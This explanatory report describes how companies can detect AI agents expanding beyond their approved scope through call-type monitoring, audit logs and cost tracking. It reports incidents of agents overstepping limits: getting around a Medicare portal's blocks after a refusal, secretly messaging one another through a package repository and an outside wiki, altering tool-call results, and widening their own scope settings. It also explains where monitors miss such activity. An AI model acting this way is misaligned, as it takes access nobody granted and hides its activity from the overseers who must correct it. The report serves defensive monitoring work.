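*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) reports that its own framework and an earlier one both detect changes in tool use with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each call type's current and baseline shares. If a type in the current period has a baseline share of zero, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite, so the monitor must first give unseen types a small artificial share. Total variation distance does not have this problem and is easier to explain to an owner.

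### A new order of calls

The 50 travel claims are hard to see in the monthly totals, but they show up when each task's calls are examined separately. For an invoice, the agent reads the mailbox, reads the purchase orders and then creates a draft. For a travel claim, it skips the purchase orders. A monitor that groups calls by task can flag every draft the agent creates without first reading the purchase orders, even if there is only one.

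In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied this idea to system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The researchers recorded short sequences of these calls while a program ran normally, then treated sequences missing from the record as possible signs of an intrusion.

Agents are harder to monitor this way because they choose their own steps. With five call types, there are 5³ = 125 possible sequences of three calls, and a month of activity could cover all the normal ones. With 50 types, 125,000 sequences are possible, but 10,000 calls contain at most 9,998 of them, so most would remain unseen, including many harmless ones.

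*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) splits each task into smaller pieces. One of its test agents reads a patient's symptoms, uses a tool to find suitable hospital departments, and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might need orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. The software infers from past logs that the two department calls are interchangeable, and splits the task into one path that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. A language model then summarises which symptoms normally lead to each path, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics.

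TraceAegis first checks a new task for paths that have not appeared before. If all the paths are familiar, a language model checks whether they fit the circumstances, so a visit to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain should fail this check. The software needs only the tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It does not need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

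Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal tasks for each agent. Half of the abnormal tasks had an unseen, malicious sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence that made no sense in context. They report the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real anomalies found and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best scores with TraceAegis were 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. The same language models scored 0.850 and 0.648 when judging the tasks without it.

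On the purchasing agent, which is the closer match to the invoice agent, TraceAegis was better at detecting calls in the wrong order than familiar sequences used in the wrong context. With each of five language models, it found all 150 unseen sequences, where the order was wrong. It found between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences, depending on the model.

In a separate exercise, a company's security testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 tasks with altered sequences. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. However, this agent has a fixed five-stage workflow, so departures from it are easier to recognise than in an agent with open-ended tasks.

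Most of this evidence concerns attacks and manufactured errors. Some of the unseen sequences did involve scope expansion, because users gave the agent a task outside its purpose, such as searching for sensitive files. But Liu and colleagues group these with sequences caused by malicious tool responses and report one result for both. They did not test a lasting change, such as a new connector that the agent uses competently every day. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) also calculates that about half of the tasks in TraceAegis's test set were abnormal, a far higher share than a company would normally see, which makes precision look better than it would be in deployment.

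TraceAegis also depends on clean training data. By design, new logs can add to the tool relationships it has learned but cannot remove them. Any unapproved path in the logs therefore remains until someone rebuilds the profile.

### When call types reveal little

Call types are most useful for detecting scope expansion when each tool does one thing. Many agents instead have a general tool, such as a shell that runs any command or a function that sends any query to a database. If the invoice agent used a database tool, a query that reads purchase orders and a query that overwrites supplier records could both appear as "run a query". The type, mix and order of calls might all stay the same, because only the arguments, the text that the agent passes to the tool, would differ.

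This problem is likely to grow. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and tracked their downloads over 16 months. It found that agents are moving from observing their environments to modifying them, increasingly through general-purpose tools.

For a database, the company can recover much of the lost information by analysing the query. The command and the table name are enough to distinguish "read purchase orders" from "update suppliers", so the monitor can treat them as different types. Shell commands are harder to classify, because a command may start a script whose contents do not appear in the call. Logs from the system the script reaches may then be the only record of what it did.

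*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much the content of arguments and replies helps detect attacks. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker had manipulated a tool's input, its output or both. One version of the detector used only metadata: the tool's name, the reply's length, and a number computed from the arguments that does not reveal their meaning. Another version used numerical representations of the text in the arguments and replies.

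The results use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5. With the same type of model, a detector using metadata scored 0.640 and one using content scored 0.917. A simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975 with content.

The metadata result depends heavily on whether the test tasks also appear in the training data. In a comparison with another type of model, metadata appeared to reach 0.898 with shared tasks, but only 0.640 with new ones. Zavrak suggests that the detector had learned which tools go with which task, not what an attack looks like. A company that tests a monitor on the same routine work used to build it could likewise overestimate how well it works.

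Even when it read the content of calls, the detector missed most of the sessions in which attackers changed only the input to a tool, for example by substituting one file path for another. It found 21 of 57 such sessions (36.8%) in a single run. Software that compares the general meaning of texts can fail to distinguish a wrong path from a right one. A list of approved folders would be a better check here, because a path is either in one of those folders or not.

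The study tested attacks rather than scope expansion, and nearly all of its attacks left the choice of tools unchanged. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how well call types reveal a new connector, which by definition changes the tools. The results are relevant when the agent uses a familiar tool on the wrong data. Reading content also has a drawback, because the monitor then handles the same confidential invoices and messages as the agent.

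Agents can access data they shouldn't even when no attacker is involved. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 simulated tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it also queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The customer query might appear as a new call type, but the mailbox search would look new only if the call type specified whose mailbox was searched.

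All 13 models accessed excess data more often than they used unpermitted tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, accessed excess data in 54.2% of tasks and used an unpermitted tool in 18.7%. The test design may explain part of the gap, because about a third of the temptations that Cao and colleagues planted concerned data and at most a fifth concerned tools. They built the tasks as a stress test, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens at work. Even so, they are a good reason to define call types by data source as well as tool name.

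### Harmless changes after an update

A software update can create new call types even though the agent is doing the same work as before. In October 2025, the code-hosting site GitHub replaced two of the tools it offers to agents, `create_issue` and `update_issue`, with a single tool called `issue_write` (GitHub, 2025). An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. After the update, an agent that had filed bug reports for months would use a call type that its baseline had never contained.

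The alert would be harmless, but the merger could also hide a real expansion of scope. An argument called `method` now specifies whether the agent is creating or updating an issue, so the tool's name no longer shows whether an agent approved only to create issues is also updating them. The monitor needs to read the argument and translate the call back into one of the two old types. Similar mergers are likely, since GitHub (2025) explained an earlier one by saying that fewer, more versatile tools make configurations leaner and the model's reasoning clearer.

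The tools available to an agent can also change with its permissions. GitHub's software now detects what certain access tokens permit and hides the tools they do not cover (GitHub, 2026). This reduces clutter, but an administrator who widens such a token's permissions may expose extra tools to the agent without changing the agent's settings.

Replacing the model can have a similar effect. Suppose the old model fetched an invoice's purchase orders one by one, and the new model fetches them all in one batch request. The monthly total falls to 7,000 calls: 5,000 mailbox reads, 1,000 batch reads and 1,000 drafts. The agent still reads the same orders for the same purpose, but the switch from individual to batch reads shifts the mix by 40%, compared with 1% for the 100 supplier updates.

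A log of changes makes such alerts quicker to resolve. If the inventory record lists the model, instruction and tool versions, the owner can see that the batch reads began on the day of the model update. Matching dates do not prove that a change is harmless. The owner still has to check that the new call type covers only approved operations and data, and should do so before anyone adds it to the baseline.

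### Choosing measures for each agent

An increase in calls that is routine for one agent can be alarming for another. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed detections. It recommends starting with broad categories, such as API call rate, volume of data accessed and error rate, then choosing specific measures for each agent. For a customer-support agent, these might be the number of outgoing emails and how often it retrieves data across customers. For a coding agent, they might be the commands it runs and how often it saves changes to the code. For a data-analysis agent, they might be the number of queries and how often those queries combine tables.

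Following this advice, the invoice agent's owner could track the number of draft payments per invoice, which should stay close to one, and the number of drafts without a purchase order. Neither measure is on AWS's general list, but both follow from the inventory record's one-sentence description of the agent's job. The owner could also track writes to anything other than draft payments, with a threshold of zero.

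AWS recommends baselines that adjust automatically for measures that vary from week to week. These reduce false alarms, but they can also rise with slow growth and so fail to flag it. AWS also suggests automated evaluations of whether an agent uses the tools expected in its field and completes the task it was given. These could catch a change of purpose that call counts don't show, if someone has described the task precisely enough to evaluate.

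GuardDuty provides another check, which companies do not have to build themselves. It analyses CloudTrail logs, which record API calls in an AWS account; flow logs, which record network connections; and DNS logs, which record the domain names that computers look up. In these logs it can detect calls from an unexpected region, unusual combinations of services, or connections with internet addresses known to be malicious.

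GuardDuty groups calls differently from an inventory record. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, it sorts unusual calls by the stage of an attack they are commonly associated with. Calls that get, describe or list resources usually belong to "discovery", which has low severity by default, while calls that delete or update resources usually belong to "impact", which has high severity. The inputs to the machine-learning model behind these alerts include who made the request, where it came from and which API it used.

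Ranking an unusual update above an unusual read also makes sense for detecting scope expansion, but GuardDuty flags behaviour that resembles an attacker's and does not compare calls with an agent's approved scope. An agent that performs an unapproved task from its usual location, using calls its account has made for months, is unlikely to trigger an alert. If the invoice agent's purchasing system runs outside AWS, CloudTrail will not record the 100 supplier updates, and the company will have to look for them in the purchasing system's own logs.

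## New systems in the audit trail

A company can combine the logs from its purchasing system, agent platform and other systems to list the systems each agent has reached, then compare that list with the inventory record. The comparison works only if each log entry identifies the right agent.

### What a usable record contains

An investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom, on what, how, when and with what result. Microsoft Purview, a set of compliance tools, keeps such records for Copilot assistants and agents built on Microsoft's services. The field names in the table below come from Microsoft's documentation of these logs and from the sample records in its *Copilot interaction events overview*. The last column shows what the invoice agent's own platform could record for one read.

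| Information | Microsoft's field | One read by the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AgentId, AgentName | AGT-014 |
| Version | AgentVersion; ModelTransparencyDetails for the model | Instructions version 1, model version 1 |
| Person represented | UserId | None; the agent acts under its own account |
| Resource | ID, Name, Type and SiteUrl, under AccessedResources | Purchase order 48213 in the purchasing system |
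| Action | Action, under AccessedResources | Read |
| Result | Status and PolicyDetails, under AccessedResources | Success |
| Sensitivity label | SensitivityLabelId, under AccessedResources | Confidential |
| Time | CreationTime | 2 July 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |

The identifier is a better link to the inventory than the name, because two agents can share a name. The version matters because the finance director approved a particular configuration. FSI-AgentGov's *Spec* treats a new version in the log as a hard signal if nobody approved a matching change.

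If an agent runs with its users' permissions, it may be able to open a folder on Monday but not on Tuesday because it is acting for a different person. Reviewers can check this in the field that records the person represented. For an agent that acts alone, the field should contain "none", since a blank could also mean that the software failed to fill it in.

Microsoft lists read, create and modify as common actions. The company using the agent has to relabel create and modify as "write" before comparing them with an inventory record like the invoice agent's. Status shows whether the action succeeded, and PolicyDetails identifies any policy that blocked it.

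Microsoft warns that when agents create content through Agent 365, its service for managing agents, the content does not inherit the labels of its sources. If one agent summarises a Restricted contract and a second agent reads the summary, the label field in the second agent's record will not show Restricted.

None of these fields records purpose. In Microsoft's sample records, the prompt and the response appear only as ID numbers. *Spec* therefore combines audit records with decision logs, which record what the agent tried to do and why.

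Anyone building a monitor should look at real records first, because information may not be in the expected field. In one of Microsoft's samples, a person uses Copilot in Word on a document called AboutElephants. The AccessedResources field is empty, and the document appears only under Contexts, a field for what the user was working on. A monitor that checked only AccessedResources would miss the document. The sample dates from 2023, so a company should also check its own recent records.

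### From log entries to a list of systems

Neither the platform nor any receiving system logs the whole path of a request. A company can combine their logs in five steps:

1. Collect the logs in one place and give them the same fields for account, action, resource and time.
2. Translate each account into an agent, using the accounts listed in the inventory.
3. Translate addresses and resource names into systems.
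4. Group the entries by agent and system, with the first and last date, the actions, and the number of successes and refusals.
5. Cross out every system in the agent's approved scope. Each remaining system needs an explanation.

Microsoft's products do part of the first step. The *Office 365 Management Activity API schema* defines common fields for records from different services, including the user, the action, the object and the time. The CloudAppEvents table in Microsoft's Defender security software gathers logs from connected cloud applications. The last step takes more work. Purview's search cannot filter by AccessedResources, so Microsoft tells administrators to export the results and filter them offline.

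Suppose the invoice agent's company keeps supplier records in a separate database behind the purchasing system. The agent sends its 1,900 reads and 100 updates to the purchasing system, which passes them on to the database under the agent's own account. The month's 12,000 calls then appear in the logs as follows.

| System | Calls in the platform's log | Calls in the system's own log | In the approved scope |
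|---|---|---|---|
| Mail system | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes, to read the invoice mailbox |
| Purchasing system | 6,000 | 6,000 | Yes, to read purchase orders |
| Payment system | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes, to create drafts |
| Supplier database | 0 | 2,000 | No |

The supplier database is new to the list of systems, and it appears there only because its own log recorded the access. In this case, the call types had already revealed the change. The list also shows where the data came from, and it would still show this if the calls had taken a route that the platform does not log.

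Now suppose the purchasing system connects to the database through one shared service account, `svc-finance`, for every request. The database still logs 2,000 queries, but under `svc-finance`. The second step can no longer assign them to AGT-014, so the supplier database disappears from the agent's list even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The company could try to recover the link by matching times in the two logs. Suppose other users make 38,000 queries through `svc-finance` that month, spread evenly over 22 working days of eight hours, or 633,600 seconds. A five-second window then contains 0.3 of their queries on average. If queries arrive independently, the chance that the window around one of the agent's calls also contains somebody else's query is 1 − e⁻⁰·³, or about 26%. For roughly a quarter of the agent's calls, the company could not tell from the times alone which query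 was the agent's. The link is more reliable if the purchasing system sends the agent's identifier with each query, so that the database can log it.

The comparison also shows which approved systems the agent isn't using. If the agent has not contacted one for six months, the owner can ask whether it still needs access.

### What a new entry can mean

When a new system appears in the audit trail, the simplest explanation is that someone has connected the agent to it. If so, the agent platform's settings should include a new connector, the platform's log should contain matching requests, and the new system's log should contain the agent's account. Unless the right person approved the connection, using it is a scope expansion.

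After a rename or migration, by contrast, calls to the old system stop when calls to the new one begin, and the volume and operations stay about the same. For instance, the invoice agent might read 4,000 purchase orders from the old software in July and 4,020 from its replacement in August. The owner should check what the account can access before updating the name in the inventory record. The replacement may combine purchase orders and supplier invoices under one role, which would widen the agent's permissions.

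An agent can also reach a system through another agent. Suppose the invoice agent asks a contracts agent for an agreed price. The contract system logs only the contracts agent's account, so the invoice agent's request appears only where the platform records requests between agents. Microsoft includes agent-to-agent interactions in its audit of Agent 365. The company can use such records to add the contract system to the invoice agent's list of systems and mark it as indirect.

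Finally, software contacts many systems in the background, such as a sign-in service or a server that supplies software packages. In another of Microsoft's samples, Copilot reads a Word document to answer a question, and the record also lists a web search plugin marked as built in. Entries like this can make up much of the list. Approving each dependency only for the action it needs, for example "package server, download only", is safer than exempting them all.

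### An approved system with a new use

A package server was central to the events that led up to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained and tested agents in isolated environments. OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package repository on its internal network, to install software. It meant most of these agents to work alone, but they began communicating by leaving files for one another in the repository.

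The first message dates from 12 May. A list of the systems the agents contacted would have shown nothing new, because OpenAI had allowed them to contact Artifactory. The action field might have been more useful. Installing a package normally requires only a download, so an agent that writes files to the repository is doing something else. But a write would have been a hard signal only if OpenAI had limited its approval to downloads.

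An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the board, but they decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The repository failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the board, but agents had set up another by 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board.

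An alert about unusual identity-related API calls exposed the agents on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had several of the relevant observations by the end of June, but no one there had all of them and understood what they meant together.

Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on DseWiki, a German wiki. An unfamiliar website like this would have been easier to spot, because it would be an obvious new entry for an agent with a short list of approved systems. Outside researchers made the activity public, and OpenAI apparently had not disclosed it. The researchers believe that OpenAI staff found out, but the evidence is circumstantial. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site.

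### Refusals followed by another route

An agent allowed to browse the open web will visit new sites every day, so a new site in its audit trail means little. Its behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*, Chetan Arora argues that monitors should look for "persistence past a refusal", and says that most look for large, obvious spikes instead.

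A refused request deserves attention when the agent then seeks the same information through a different account, tool or system. If a login expires and the agent repeats the same request after renewing it, that is an ordinary retry.

Suppose the purchasing system denies the invoice agent access to a supplier contract. The agent then searches the invoice mailbox and finds a copy attached to an earlier message from the supplier. The agent is allowed to read that mailbox, so the second step looks normal by itself. To connect the two steps, a monitor needs a task number on every record and some indication of what the agent was looking for. It is easier to build a rule that flags any task in which the agent is denied access and then uses a system for the first time, but that rule would miss this example because the agent already uses the mailbox.

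*Spec* suggests a related soft signal, a week-over-week rise in policy blocks. This can reveal an agent that keeps running into limits, but an agent that is blocked once and then finds a way around the block would hardly change the weekly count.

The monitor also has to check whether the agent received the refusal. Under some data-loss policies in Agent 365, the agent is unaware that the software has blocked its action, so repeated attempts are not evidence that it ignored a refusal. Microsoft tells the owner to monitor these policies actively.

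OpenAI's investigation supports the concern about dead ends. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Like the ScopeBench results, this suggests that agents are most likely to look for unapproved routes when the approved ones fail.

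### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent failed to get data from one Australian government body, turned to another and gained unauthorised access there. No customer had deployed the agent. OpenAI writes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed the websites during internal training and evaluation. The model was experimental, OpenAI did not intend to release it, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. The case therefore provides little evidence of how often a finished product would do the same.

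The task was ordinary research. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI explaining that the agent had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI expected its models to answer such questions from published statistics. That expectation is the closest thing here to an approved scope, and it limits which data sources the agent should use.

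Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in universal time.

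Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent found a way around the portal's blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, but did not access individual patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI found the access only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, Canberra time, the company emailed Services Australia's public tip-off address, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The email arrived 12 weeks after the access and at least four weeks after OpenAI learned of it. The company has apologised for its handling of the case.

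Live monitoring can be much faster. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent in a restricted environment contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Indian Express.

OpenAI's account of the Medicare incident also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September included credentials among the material the model retrieved. The later account is more serious, so a first reading of the logs should count as provisional.

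Marles initially described the agents' interactions with three other Australian sites as entirely normal. OpenAI later reported that a model had received configuration data and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents also retrieved reporting settings from a Victorian health agency, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether the agency meant that information to be accessible. Even a complete log cannot show whether a visitor read more than it should have if the website's owner has not decided what visitors may read.

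OpenAI was still searching for further cases in early October. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the search covers 50 petabytes of data and that OpenAI uses AI to help sift through it. The company is checking month by month for unauthorised access to websites, changes to them, and the use of passwords and other credentials. It had notified more than 100 organisations. On 29 September, the review found that a New South Wales government site with non-public bushfire data had been accessed in June, making it the sixth Australian government site involved.

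The whole review reportedly costs more than US$500,000 a day, a figure that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) attributes to the Guardian. The Medicare incident is a small part of that review. OpenAI expects the work to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

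Part of this work is finding out afterwards which outside systems the agents reached. An ordinary company has far less data to search, but it can also save effort by listing these systems as the records arrive. The invoice agent's 12,000 monthly calls are then summarized in a four-line list.

### Missing records and wrong names

A system can be missing from the list because nobody logged the access. Microsoft includes audit logs for its own Copilot products and for agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents. For other companies' AI applications, the customer has to switch on a service that charges by the record, and Microsoft keeps those logs for 180 days. An annual review would find about half the year's records gone. In OpenAI's case, nearly eight weeks passed between the access and its discovery, so a log kept for only 30 days would no longer have held the record.

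Records can also be missing for particular kinds of agent. Asböck (2026), in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, tested whether the log captured administrators' changes to agents. The log recorded his blocks on some agents, but contained nothing about Microsoft's prebuilt agents or agents made in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, even when he had blocked them. This was one practitioner's test in February 2026, and Microsoft may have changed the logs since. A company can run a similar check by having each agent perform a known action and looking for it in the logs.

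Some records name the wrong actor. If the invoice agent signed in as Ruth Keller, the mail server would log her as the reader of every message the agent opened. The agent's list would be too short, and an investigator might blame her for what the agent did. Attributing everything logged under her name to the agent would be equally wrong, because she also reads mail herself.

An unregistered agent is worse because it has no inventory record to match. FSI-AgentGov's *Control 1.2 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Registration Plane Integrity)* warns that when an agent runs on an unregistered identity, audit logs cannot attribute its actions and responders cannot cleanly disable it.

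An approved agent can read the wrong data in an approved system. Suppose the purchasing system holds orders for three subsidiaries. The invoice agent is approved to read one subsidiary's orders, but its credential gives it access to all three. If it read another subsidiary's order, the audit trail would record a successful read by AGT-014 in an approved system. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested a similar problem in services that keep several customers' data separate. In 41 trials, they gave an agent a plausible reason to request another customer's data. The agent requested it in 26 trials, and the service allowed every request because the credential was valid for both customers. The resource field therefore has to include the customer or subsidiary as well as the system.

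Scripts that the agent runs through a shell also leave gaps in the list. Network logs can show which systems a script contacted, though usually not what it did on each one.

### Records that an investigator can trust

The most useful remedy is a separate account for each agent. Microsoft's advice to audit an agent instance "as you would a user" is only practical if the instance has its own identity. When an agent acts for a person, the record should contain both names. The company can also tie the credential to a narrower scope. Baig and colleagues removed the choice of customer from the tool and derived it from the credential, so the agent could not use the tool to request another customer's data. In 12 of 56 trials, agents still escaped the limit by changing scope settings they had permission to change.

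The agent should not be able to change its own log either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A platform log that only stores what a tool appears to return can therefore be wrong from the start.

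Hua and colleagues propose a way to detect later changes. It relies on a hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. After record number *n*, the logging software computes

*hₙ* = H(*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*)

where *T₁* to *Tₙ* are all the records so far and H is the hash function. It signs the result and sends it to the user. If someone later deletes record 40 of 100, the remaining records no longer produce the hash that the user received after record 100. The software also stores hashes on a public blockchain at intervals, for users who do not keep them. Inside a company, a separate store run by the security team could serve the same purpose. *Control 1.2* applies the idea to periodic reviews, where each evidence file includes the hash of the previous one.

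A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the software computed the hash, but not that the record was true or complete. Hua and colleagues assume that the software logs every call correctly, and they exclude work that an agent hands to another agent without such logging.

Their tests also show that an intact log can omit information needed to detect violations. The system checks the log against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted email recipients. Across three sets of test tasks, it found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the missed violations depended on information that existed only in conversation, such as whether the user had agreed to an action. When the researchers had the agents' software record approvals and security-relevant actions as structured data, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7%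 to 7.4%.

Logs from the target system provide an independent check, because the agent's platform does not write them. The company can compare their counts with the platform's every month. If the supplier database logs 2,000 queries under the agent's account and the platform has no matching requests, the agent may have used an unlogged route, or somebody else may have its password. If the platform reports 1,000 draft payments and the payment system has 990, the missing ten may be failed calls, lost log entries or false results. The owner should resolve either difference before correcting the inventory record, but the possibility of a stolen password is reason enough to suspend the account at once.

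This check is not available for systems that belong to others. OpenAI could search its own records for visits to the Medicare portal, but only Services Australia had the server's logs. The operator of a public website can often identify a visitor only by internet address, so it may be unable to tell which agent visited, or even that the visitor was an agent.

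## Unexpected cost increases

A model provider records an agent's work to bill for it, so the bill is evidence from outside the logs of the company running the agent. But the bill combines many kinds of change in one total, and several of them are unrelated to scope.

### What makes up the bill

An agent's cost for a month is

cost = *N* × *m* × *t* × *p* + tool fees + computing

where *N* is the number of tasks, *m* the average number of model calls per task, *t* the average number of tokens per model call, and *p* the price per token. Tool fees are charges from other services, such as a company that sells credit reports. Computing covers the machines and storage that the agent uses, for example to run scripts.

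A model call is one request to the language model, whereas the API calls in earlier sections went to other systems. Suppose the invoice agent makes one API call after each model call, and the platform ends the task once the draft payment exists. An invoice that takes ten API calls then also takes ten model calls. With 1,000 invoices a month, 4,000 tokens per call and a price of $5 per million tokens, the model bill is

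1,000 × 10 × 4,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $200.

The single price is a simplification, since providers usually charge different rates for input, output and repeated text that they have stored.

Now suppose the agent starts to maintain supplier records, as in the call-mix example. The 2,000 extra calls a month amount to two per invoice. The agent now makes 12 model calls per invoice, averaging 5,000 tokens each, and the bill rises to $300. The number of calls grows by 20% and the tokens per call by 25%, so the bill grows by half (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5).

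The calls get longer because the platform sends the model the task's history again at every step. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, report that in coding agents the final answer accounts for only a small part of the tokens used. If the first call has *s* tokens and every later call is *d* tokens longer than the one before, the average over *m* calls is

*t* = *s* + *d*(*m* − 1)/2.

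With *s* = 1,300 and *d* = 600, ten calls average 4,000 tokens and twelve average 4,600. The other 400 tokens in the example come from the descriptions of the new supplier tools given to the model. If the platform includes these descriptions in every call, they cost money even when the agent never uses the tools. Over 10,000 calls, they would add 4 million tokens, or $20. A rise in tokens per call can therefore reveal a new connector before the agent first uses it.

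Tool fees can exceed the whole model bill. If someone connects the invoice agent to a credit-report service that charges $0.50 per lookup, checking every invoice would cost $500 a month. The service's name on the bill is better evidence than the amount, because the service is not on the approved list of tools. A charge from it is a hard signal if this agent incurred it.

### One total, several explanations

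The invoice agent's bill can reach $300 without any expansion, and it can stay at $200 despite one.

| Case | Invoices | Model calls per invoice | Tokens per call | Tokens per invoice | Price per million tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 | $5.00 | $200 |
| Supplier records added | 1,000 | 12 | 5,000 | 60,000 | $5.00 | $300 |
| Higher price | 1,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 | $7.50 | $300 |
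| More invoices | 1,500 | 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 | $5.00 | $300 |
| Supplier records added, lower price | 1,000 | 12 | 5,000 | 60,000 | $3.33 | $200 |

Tokens per invoice separate the two cases with supplier records from the rest. Before suspecting scope expansion, the owner should check the factors in this order:

1. Price. The owner can remove its effect by comparing tokens instead of dollars. A switch to a more expensive model or the end of a discount may explain the whole increase.
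2. Number of tasks. The accounts system can show how many supplier invoices arrived, without relying on the agent's own count. The owner should also check what the tasks were. If the 500 extra items are travel claims, the agent has taken on a new kind of work, and the growth in volume is itself the expansion.
3. Model calls per task and tokens per call. Neither changes when only the price or the number of similar tasks changes, so a lasting rise in either needs an explanation.

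Even a rise in tokens per task may be harmless. Suppliers may be sending longer invoices, or someone may have lengthened the agent's instructions. A new model may also use more tokens for the same work. Khan (2026) points out in *Token Budgets* that providers of reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which the customer's usual limit on output does not cover. The call types from the same period can show whether the extra tokens went into new kinds of action.

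### Assigning costs to one agent

The owner can check these factors only if the company knows which costs belong to the agent. The company can give each agent its own key or project with the model provider, or attach a tag such as `agent=AGT-014` to everything the agent uses.

The available cost breakdowns depend partly on the provider. According to Bigeye, a vendor of data-monitoring software, OpenAI's usage dashboard divides costs by user and project and does not support custom tags. Anthropic's basic usage reports divide them by workspace and API key. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several companies, lets users tag model calls through an "application inference profile", according to the blog Barking Iguana.

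AWS's *Agent cost visibility and attribution* warns that inconsistent tags silently break the link between costs and agents. If an employee writes a script to maintain supplier records and forgets the tag, the script's computing costs go into the untagged remainder of the bill, for which nobody may feel responsible. A company should therefore also watch the untagged total.

Cost increases are harder to detect when agents share a key. If ten agents that each cost $200 a month use the same key, the total is $2,000, and a $100 increase from the invoice agent's expansion raises it by only 5%. If the company also saves $100 that month by retiring a feature of another agent, the total does not change. The platform's own logs can still break down the total by agent if they record the agent and token count for every model call.

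Separate keys do not show which agent caused a cost. When the travel-booking agent forwards hotel bills to the invoice agent, the cost of processing them appears under the invoice agent's key. AWS's *AGENTCOST05-BP02 Implement distributed cost tracing for multi-agent workflows* recommends an identifier that follows a piece of work through every agent, tool call and memory operation. The owner could then see that a travel booking caused part of the invoice agent's costs.

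### AWS's alert thresholds

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, because detectors with too little history raise false alarms. AWS's CloudWatch software then learns a normal range for measures such as tokens per session, frequency of tool calls and cost per completed task. The range depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely normal values scatter around their average. AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three.

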